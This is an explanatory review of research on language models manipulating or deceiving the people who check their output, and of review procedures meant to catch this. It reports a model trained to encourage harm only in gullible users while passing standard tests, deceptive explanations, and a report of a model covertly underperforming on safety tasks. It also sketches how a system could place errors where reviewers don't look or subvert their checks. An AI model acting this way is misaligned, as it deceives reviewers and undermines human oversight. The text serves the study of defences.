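Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, reports nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, learned more about it, then stated their opinion again. They could also act on their opinion with what they believed was real money, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

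A third of the participants read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to a model that had a covert goal but had instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. For the rest, the model had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

The explicit instructions changed the model's behaviour much more than people's. In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies with those instructions and 8.8% without them. Yet both versions changed people's views about equally often, and more often than the cards did. In the investment experiments, the instructions made the model better at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing opinions or getting people to stake money. On supplements, they did make reversals more common.

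Some tactics may have backfired. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while attacks on an out-group were associated with more movement. These are correlations, and the model may have tried harder with people who were resisting it.

The study provides little evidence about the biases that matter most for reviewers. The judge looked for eight tactics, including false urgency, guilt and pressure to conform, but not for flattery or agreement with a person's existing view. The study also had no neutral model for comparison, so the advantage over the cards could come from simply having a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised manipulation to future work and report conflicting earlier research on tailored persuasion. One group found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were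 significantly more persuasive, while another found that personalisation made little difference compared with the number of facts in a message.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, examined whether anyone could predict who would be swayed. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, sometimes with a hidden goal behind the answers, and measured how far one relevant belief moved on a 100-point scale. Of nine existing measures of manipulative or persuasive language, eight had no reliable relationship with the size of the shift, and the best had a correlation of only 0.14.

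Language models that read the whole conversation did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual shifts. Giving them the person's demographic details and personality scores barely helped. Only one of the four models clearly improved, and GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453. So a general profile may be of little use for predicting what will sway a particular person. A clerk's own forecast for a particular company would probably be more informative, but the experiment didn't include anything that specific.

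### Models that learned whom to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows most directly how targeting could arise from training. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded it for sensible advice, but a minority, which the paper calls gameable, rewarded it for encouragement.

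When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. The descriptions of gameable users suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still treated the two groups differently when the researchers removed those hints and left other differences in place.

Even a group this small can matter, because a model gets higher ratings by treating it differently. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users are gameable and give a thumbs-up only when the model encourages harm, while the other 980 do so only when it behaves well. A model that behaves well with everyone gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages harm in everyone gets 20. A model that tells the two groups apart gets all 1,000. The gain of 20 is small, but nothing in the ratings offsets it.

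The researchers also effectively ran the counterfactual test by giving the trained model two nearly identical conversations in which only the user's character differed. The model encouraged the gullible user and gave the independent one appropriate advice. This is targeted exploitation by the definition used here, because the advice depended on what the model had picked up about the user.

It is much less clear whether the model was aiming at approval. Williams and colleagues read the reasoning that a similar model wrote before answering, and found that it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The model sometimes expressed a willingness to manipulate people for their own benefit, but only rarely an openly harmful motive. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. When they confronted the model about treating users differently,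 it tended either to refuse to continue or to "admit" that it tailored its answers. A firm that asks its software for its reasons could therefore get a refusal, a confession or a sincere-sounding excuse from the same system.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. The model with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original, because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. The counterfactual test can also miss manipulation if it doesn't vary the relevant cue. For example, a firm that varies only whether a clerk hopes for a rise or a fall will miss software that responds to how tired the clerk seems.

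These experiments involved no real people, and the researchers decided in advance what gameable users would reward, so the results don't measure how many people are gameable. They show that if such people exist and leave recognisable clues, a model can learn to identify them through ordinary training on ratings. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour when the researchers trained them on gameable feedback.

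### Reasons given for false verdicts

Output can mislead a person without being tailored to them. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated how true a series of statements seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. Half of the participants saw only the verdict, and half also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. The reasons came from GPT-3, which is now a very old model.

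For false news headlines, a wrong verdict on its own raised belief by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. This task resembles review more than shopping does, because people were judging whether something was correct and had already committed to an answer.

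The finding in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds. Deceptive explanations moved people's ratings about 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did. But someone who already believes a true headline has more room to lower their rating than to raise it. If participants' first ratings were mostly on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations would have produced bigger changes even if both kinds were equally persuasive. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

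Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines slightly more among people who said they knew more about the topic. Participants believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the stated reason didn't support the verdict. The researchers picked the most suitable of several explanations that GPT-3 wrote and showed the same words to everyone who saw a given explanation, so they measured the effect of selected deception without targeting.

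### From consumers to assigned reviewers

Like the chatbot experiments on validation, these studies involved no assigned reviewers. Sabour and colleagues' participants chose between invented, unbranded products for an imaginary customer, so they had few convictions to defend and nothing outside the conversation to check claims against. The clerk has a source table and a duty to find mistakes, which should make the clerk harder to steer. But the clerk uses the same software hundreds of times, so the software has many more chances to pick up on the clerk's habits than it would in a single conversation.

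The system also needs information about the reviewer. Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training usually has none about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Workplace software could have much more, if it stores each clerk's corrections or lets clerks type in their own estimates. It is possible to infer a particular person's mistaken beliefs. Bo and colleagues did so for every student in their debugging experiment, though with the solutions at hand.

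How much would such knowledge be worth? Let $w$ be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer approves when they fit the reviewer's leaning, and $u$ the share when they go against it. Suppose the system can make any error in either direction, and guesses the leaning correctly with probability $g$. Then

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = g\,w + (1-g)\,u,$$

and the gain over guessing at random is $(g - \tfrac{1}{2})(w - u)$. With the 60% and 40% from the earlier example, a system that guesses right 80% of the time gets 56% of its errors approved, compared with 50% for one that knows nothing. Perfect knowledge would raise that to 60%, or 30 errors out of 50.

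By comparison, training raised false acceptance by 18 to 24 percentage points in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, whose model had no information about its evaluators. Those increases may be unusually large, and the 60% and 40% are invented. Still, the formula shows that targeting helps the system only if reviewers are much less careful with welcome errors than with unwelcome ones. If they approve nearly everything, or check everything equally well, information about their leanings helps the system very little, and weaknesses that all reviewers share are the bigger worry.

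Researchers could test whether a system can target a reviewer by showing reviewers the same wrong figures with three kinds of explanation: one written for nobody in particular, one adapted to the reviewer's own leaning, and one adapted to somebody else's. The third matters most because it would be written with as much effort and polish as the second. If reviewers approved no more errors with the second than with the third, any advantage over the first would come from better writing rather than from knowing the reviewer. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

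Misbehaviour at work does not establish that a system manipulates its reviewers. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and did not say that it was doing less on the safety tasks. This is evidence of undisclosed poor work, but not of exploiting reviewers' biases.

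## Review procedures that reduce these biases

A firm that buys its software can rarely retrain it, but it can change how its clerks review the output. The argument's fourth premise is that such changes don't fully remove the effect of the reviewers' biases. A new procedure could miss many errors even when they occur by chance. It could also work well against chance errors but fail against a system that adapts, for example because its developers retrain it on the output that reviewers approve.

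Researchers have tested some measures and only proposed others:

| Measure | Tendency it mainly targets | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for both answers | Confirmation bias, automation bias | Tested |
| Online research with suggested questions | Automation bias | Tested |
| Judging before seeing the output | Automation bias | Tested, mixed results |
| Warnings about AI error | Automation bias | Tested, mixed results |
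| Explanations | Automation bias | Tested, mixed results |
| Planted errors | Automation bias | Tested in visual search, proposed for AI output |
| Blind second reviewer | Any leaning the two reviewers don't share | Two searchers tested, mixed results; blind review of AI output proposed |
| Keeping the reviewer's views from the system | Confirmation bias, desire for validation | Proposed |

### Arguments for both answers

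People are most prone to confirmation bias when they have only one answer in mind, so an obvious remedy is to make them consider the other one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*. (Scalable oversight is research on how people can check AI systems that are more capable than they are.)

In their first study, 192 people each answered four hard two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered on their own and then questioned GPT-3.5, a now very old chatbot. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, but participants knew only that it was usually right.

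On their own, participants were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. With the chatbot's help they reached 71%, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot got wrong, but their overall score implies that they missed about 100 of the 576 it got right.

Good questioning explains only some of the 72 successes. In 20, the chatbot itself argued for the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues credit 40 to participants who got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. They point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competently deceptive system or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

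Half of the participants had first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, and they deferred less. The average shift would leave an undecided person about 83% confident in the chatbot's answer without the arguments and about 74% confident with them. Participants who read both arguments also did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

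However, overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments worsened participants' Brier scores, which measure how far stated probabilities are from the truth (0.376 compared with 0.329; lower is better). Recchia and colleagues explain that participants without the arguments were more confident in the chatbot, which was usually right. A firm might accept the worse scores if missing an error is much worse for it than rechecking a correct answer.

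The chance to earn a £6 bonus had no detectable effect on the participants who knew about it. But the bonus didn't depend on their own answers. They would receive it only if GPT-3.5 became at least 10 percentage points more accurate when it imitated their way of questioning, and nobody earned it. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether paying reviewers to be accurate helps, though the small accuracy bonus that Beck and colleagues offered also made no difference.

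This procedure could easily fail against a manipulative system because the same model writes both arguments. The model could write a weak argument for the right answer, and the reviewer would take the weakness as evidence against that answer. One alternative is debate, in which two copies of a model argue against each other in front of a judge. Debate has outperformed a single AI adviser in experiments where the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. But Recchia and colleagues know of no published test with human judges in which a procedure of this kind did better than showing people a leading model's answer and its reasons.

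### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Participants in the first study could consult only the chatbot. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks and could search the web. For each question, participants stated how confident they were in each answer, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgement. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

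Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had suggested they research to check its answer. The questions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others and 75% for GPT-4. In the first wave of the study, the questions seemed to do slight harm (72% compared with 74%), but the gap disappeared in the second wave, when participants could earn $15 for each correct answer and had more freedom over how long to spend.

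One reason may be that the suggestions were poor. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong would help a non-expert find the right answer. A manipulative system could make its suggestions worse on purpose. The clerk's software might suggest checking that a figure matches the table, which it does, without mentioning that, according to a footnote, the table covers only half the company.

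After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

It can be reasonable to become more confident in an answer after searching for evidence against it and finding none. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and research exposes 10 of the 25 wrong ones without casting doubt on any right one. Of the other 90 answers, 75 are right, so a person who finds nothing against an answer should go from 75% to 83% confident in it. But average confidence in the 25 wrong answers should still fall from 75% to 50%, because it drops to zero for the 10 that research exposed.

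People who weigh evidence correctly should on average become less confident in wrong answers as they learn more. The participants became more confident, so they must have misjudged what they found or what it meant to find nothing. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, arguing that people believed the AI's answer and then set out to confirm it. If so, automation bias led participants to accept the answer at first, and confirmation bias then made them less likely to give it up.

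Another possible explanation is that the study had only 12 wrong answers, on subjects where a quick web search may mislead anyone. A large group that researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers would help to settle this, but the study had only ten such people. They averaged 73%, much like the others, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

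### Why earlier results looked better

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had more hopeful results. People who talked to a chatbot outscored both unaided people and the chatbot alone on a test of factual knowledge and a reading test. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the chatbot contributed to the higher scores.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found signs of a simpler strategy on the factual test. In 399 attempts at questions, people who answered correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly. People did best when they sent none. Perhaps they answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them.

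A reviewer who answers the questions they know and defers to the chatbot on the rest can outscore the chatbot without finding any flaw in its reasoning. If the reviewer knows the answers to 20 out of 100 questions, and the chatbot is right on 75% of both those questions and the rest, the reviewer gets the 20 right and another 60 by deferring. That makes 80, compared with 75 for the chatbot alone. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer scores 96, only one more than the chatbot. The advantage disappears once the chatbot correctly answers every question the reviewer knows.

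The number of messages doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since they probably also talked longer about questions they found hard. The reanalysis found no such pattern on the reading test, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story and could rarely know the answer beforehand, so the hopeful result on that test may reflect real cooperation. A clerk with the source table is in a similar position, because they can look something up instead of judging how convincing the software sounds.

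### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's answer has at least thought about the question. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this procedure with 150 people in Spain and three simulated criminal cases. Each case included witness testimony pointing towards guilt or innocence and an assessment from a supposed AI system, which was wrong about the last case. One group saw the assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group judged first and saw the assessment afterwards.

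On the last case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. The people who judged first then saw the wrong assessment too. When they had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right verdict, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. This difference could be due to chance.

Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong verdict. The false acceptance rates were 14% (10 of 74) for people who judged first and 20% (15 of 76) for the others, again too close to tell apart. Nearly half of each group chose a "medium" probability of guilt. A clerk who has to approve or reject a figure has no such middle option, and the experiment can't show which verdict these people would have chosen without it.

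A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer testimony, but judging first again made no detectable difference to the outcome. About 30% of each group gave the right verdict in all three cases where the AI was wrong. Agudo and colleagues also describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which judging first reduced but didn't eliminate deference to wrong advice. Judging first may therefore work for some tasks and not others.

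Having clerks record an estimate before they see the software's answer may also make false confirmation more likely. A clerk who has written down a wrong estimate has a reason to want it confirmed, and software with access to the estimate can repeat it. The firm should therefore hide the first estimate from the software. The firm can still use the record to measure how often clerks abandon a right answer after seeing a wrong one.

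Agudo and colleagues go further and suggest that people make the decision, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party settle any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement, and it would miss any error on which the clerk and the software agree, because the third party would see only disagreements. To catch those errors, the firm would have to recheck a random sample of the figures on which the two agreed.

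The third party must also not make disagreeing too much trouble. Agudo and colleagues based their experiment on a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, where officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. An official who wants to change the estimate needs another person's approval. Officials may sometimes agree with the tool to avoid this extra work, since having to type in corrections also made reviewers more lenient in the emissions experiment.

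### Warnings about AI error

Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes is cheap, and Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested it in three experiments. Participants sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on 10, always on the same kind of sample. The table shows how often participants misclassified those samples:

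| Experiment | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 29% | 13% or 20%, depending on wording | Not tested |
| 2 (198 people) | About 30% | About 17% | Not tested |
| 3 (243 people) | 35% | 32% | 4% |

In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the errors is better, because only the first wording produced a clear improvement over giving no information. However, the difference between the two wordings (13% and 20%) could be due to chance.

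In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes seemed to work well. The third experiment used the same warning with more people, and it had no significant effect while the AI was giving suggestions. Afterwards, when everyone worked without the AI, warned participants misclassified 15% of such samples and unwarned participants 24%. Vicente and Matute think the warning gave some protection at this stage, because only the unwarned group still did clearly worse than people who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

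The experiment included a group without AI, a baseline that many experiments on automation bias lack. That group almost never made these mistakes. People who saw the AI's wrong suggestion made them about a third of the time, even though they could have seen that it was wrong by looking at the picture.

In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and both warned and unwarned participants estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. But a reviewer can know how often a system errs without knowing which of its answers to doubt. A system could exploit this by being reliable where the reviewer tends to look and placing its errors elsewhere.

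A warning about flattery might work differently, because a reviewer can notice a compliment more easily than an error. But affirmation influenced the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study just as much when they knew it came from an AI, so knowing the source may not be enough to protect reviewers.

### Explanations

An explanation might help a reviewer see where an answer went wrong, or it might just make the answer more convincing. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the research, reports that explanations can reduce excessive reliance on AI in complex problems, especially when they make the AI's mistakes obvious. In one experiment, explanations also stopped people from relying on AI too little.

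Vicente and Matute note that other experiments found that explanations increased excessive reliance on AI. They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

These results can all be true if the effect of an explanation depends on how easily the reviewer can check it. If the software highlights the table row and footnote behind a figure, the clerk can see within seconds that it used the wrong year. If it writes a paragraph about its careful method, the clerk has more to read and nothing to check it against. The people who judged deceptive explanations in Danry and colleagues' experiment also had nothing to check them against, and the explanations moved them further towards the wrong verdict.

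A manipulative system has an incentive to avoid explanations that expose its mistakes. The firm should therefore decide what the software must show, such as the page, the row and all the footnotes. Even then, the software could cite a real row that doesn't answer the question, so the clerk still needs to know the reporting rules.

### Planted errors

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that many airports insert pictures of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners then see threats more often and get feedback, and the airport can measure how well they do. A firm could similarly insert wrong figures into a clerk's work, as long as it removed them before anyone used the data.

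Laboratory evidence suggests that adding trials with feedback can help people find rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the real displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, students found more of the Ts in the real displays. They almost never reported a T that wasn't there, so they had not simply become readier to say yes.

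(In one version, every added display contained a T. In the other, which was about equally effective, half did.)

When students had to look for two different letters, however, planting one of them mainly helped them find that one. Eye tracking showed that the planted letters guided their attention towards similar shapes but didn't make them inspect more of the display. A clerk who gets used to finding planted typing errors may therefore be no better at noticing a figure that breaks the reporting rules, the kind of error reviewers missed most often in the emissions experiment.

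A field experiment with recruiters gives indirect support for planting errors in AI output. Harvard D3 describes how Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 CVs each, some with an AI about 85% accurate and others with one about 75% accurate. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. Those with the less accurate AI spent more time on each application and outperformed those with the more accurate one. Expecting errors seems to have kept them alert, but nobody planted errors in a good system's output, so it is unclear whether that would have the same effect.

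Planted errors would also let the firm measure the false acceptance rate, because it knows which figures are wrong. Suppose it adds 50 wrong figures to the usual 1,000, and the clerk approves 20 of them. The clerk's false acceptance rate for such errors is then about 40%, though with a sample of only 50, it could plausibly be between 27% and 54%. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* recommends tests like this but warns that reviewers who know about them may behave differently. That could help a firm that mainly wants its clerks to be careful, but it would make the measurement less accurate.

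The software can't prevent the firm from planting errors, so this measure is harder to defeat than an explanation. But a clerk could catch every planted error and still approve the software's own, if those fit the clerk's expectations and the planted ones don't. The firm could therefore plant some errors that fit the clerk's expectations and some that don't. If the clerk approved 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second, the firm would know roughly how much a system could gain by exploiting that clerk's confirmation bias. It could test the desire for validation by attaching a compliment to half of the planted errors and comparing the approval rates.

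A manipulative system could also use the results. If the firm retrained its software on the clerk's decisions, it would have to leave out the planted figures, because the software could otherwise learn from them which errors the clerk misses.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict

If two clerks each miss 40% of errors, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%. With 50 wrong figures, 8 would pass instead of 20. But more correct figures would be rejected. If each clerk wrongly rejects 5% of the 950 correct figures, and either clerk can reject a figure alone, needless rejections rise from about 48 to 93.

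The second clerk should not know the first clerk's verdict, since a colleague's approval could bias the second check much as a machine's answer does. But hiding the verdict doesn't make the clerks' mistakes independent. Suppose that half of the 50 errors fit what everyone in the office expects, and each clerk approves 70% of those and 10% of the others. Each clerk alone still lets 20 errors through. Together they let through about 12 or 13, nearly all of which fit the office's expectations. If their mistakes were independent, they would let through 8.

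In visual search, the evidence that a second searcher helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it didn't. These studies didn't involve AI output, where the two reviewers would also both trust the software. The second clerk could find the figure in the table without seeing the software's answer, which takes longer but prevents the clerk from deferring to it.

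A system that learned one clerk's habits would have more trouble manipulating a second clerk whose leanings it didn't know, especially if the firm picked that clerk at random. It could still exploit weaknesses that both clerks share, such as a liking for tidy explanations, as easily as before. The best second reviewer may therefore be someone who expects a different result, even if no more skilled than the first.

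### Keeping the reviewer's views from the system

Software can't repeat an estimate it has never seen. If clerks ask "What were the company's emissions?" instead of "Emissions were about 40,000 tonnes, weren't they?", its answer could still match their estimate by chance, but a match will be real evidence. In the earlier example of the echoing system, removing the echo would raise the confidence that a match justifies from 64% to 86%.

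Some experiments suggest that this measure would work, though they did not test it for reviewing output. Models agreed inappropriately more often when Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave them a matching user profile. Bo and colleagues' agreeable chatbot had little to agree with when asked open questions. A firm can also use this measure without access to the model, whereas penalizing agreement during training requires the developer's help.

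To hide a clerk's opinions from the software, the firm would have to withhold the clerk's past corrections and approvals as well as the estimate. Software that stores the corrections can infer what the clerk expects, and software that its developers retrain on the approvals can learn the same expectations without storing anything about the clerk. The firm would also lose useful information, because a clerk who has phoned the company may know something that the table doesn't show. One solution is to let clerks enter facts and sources but not the figure they expect.

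Keeping a reviewer's views completely secret from an AI system prevents it from tailoring its output to agree with them, which could otherwise win it extra approvals. The system could still use tidy explanations and flattery that work on everyone, such as praise for each reviewer's diligence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias. The article does not mention confirmation bias or the desire for validation. It probably wouldn't cover the clerk's emissions software, since the Act doesn't list reading figures from company reports as a high-risk use.

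These duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Providers and deployers already have a more general duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

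Critics doubt that awareness achieves much. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people are generally unable to provide the oversight such policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security. Agudo and colleagues also cite Green for the point that judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own. Vicente and Matute summarise two legal analyses from 2023, by Laux and by Lazcoz and de Hert, as saying that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or how to ensure that human intervention is meaningful.

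The experiments largely support the critics who doubt that making reviewers aware of these biases is enough. The general warning in Vicente and Matute's third experiment made no clear difference while the AI was on, and the doctors in the Pakistani trial still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training.

A defender of Article 14 can reply that it requires more than awareness. A reviewer who understands a system's limits and can override it is better placed than one who has only read a warning. For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, the article also generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to specify how providers can comply, so the vagueness that worries the legal critics may be temporary.

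That is a fair defence of the law as a whole, but it depends on what the standards say. A provider could satisfy a weak standard with a training video about automation bias, and its reviewers might approve as many errors as before. Adding the desire for validation to the list of things to be aware of would probably change just as little. A standard that required deployers to plant errors, including ones their reviewers would welcome, and report how many the reviewers approved would at least show whether the oversight was working.
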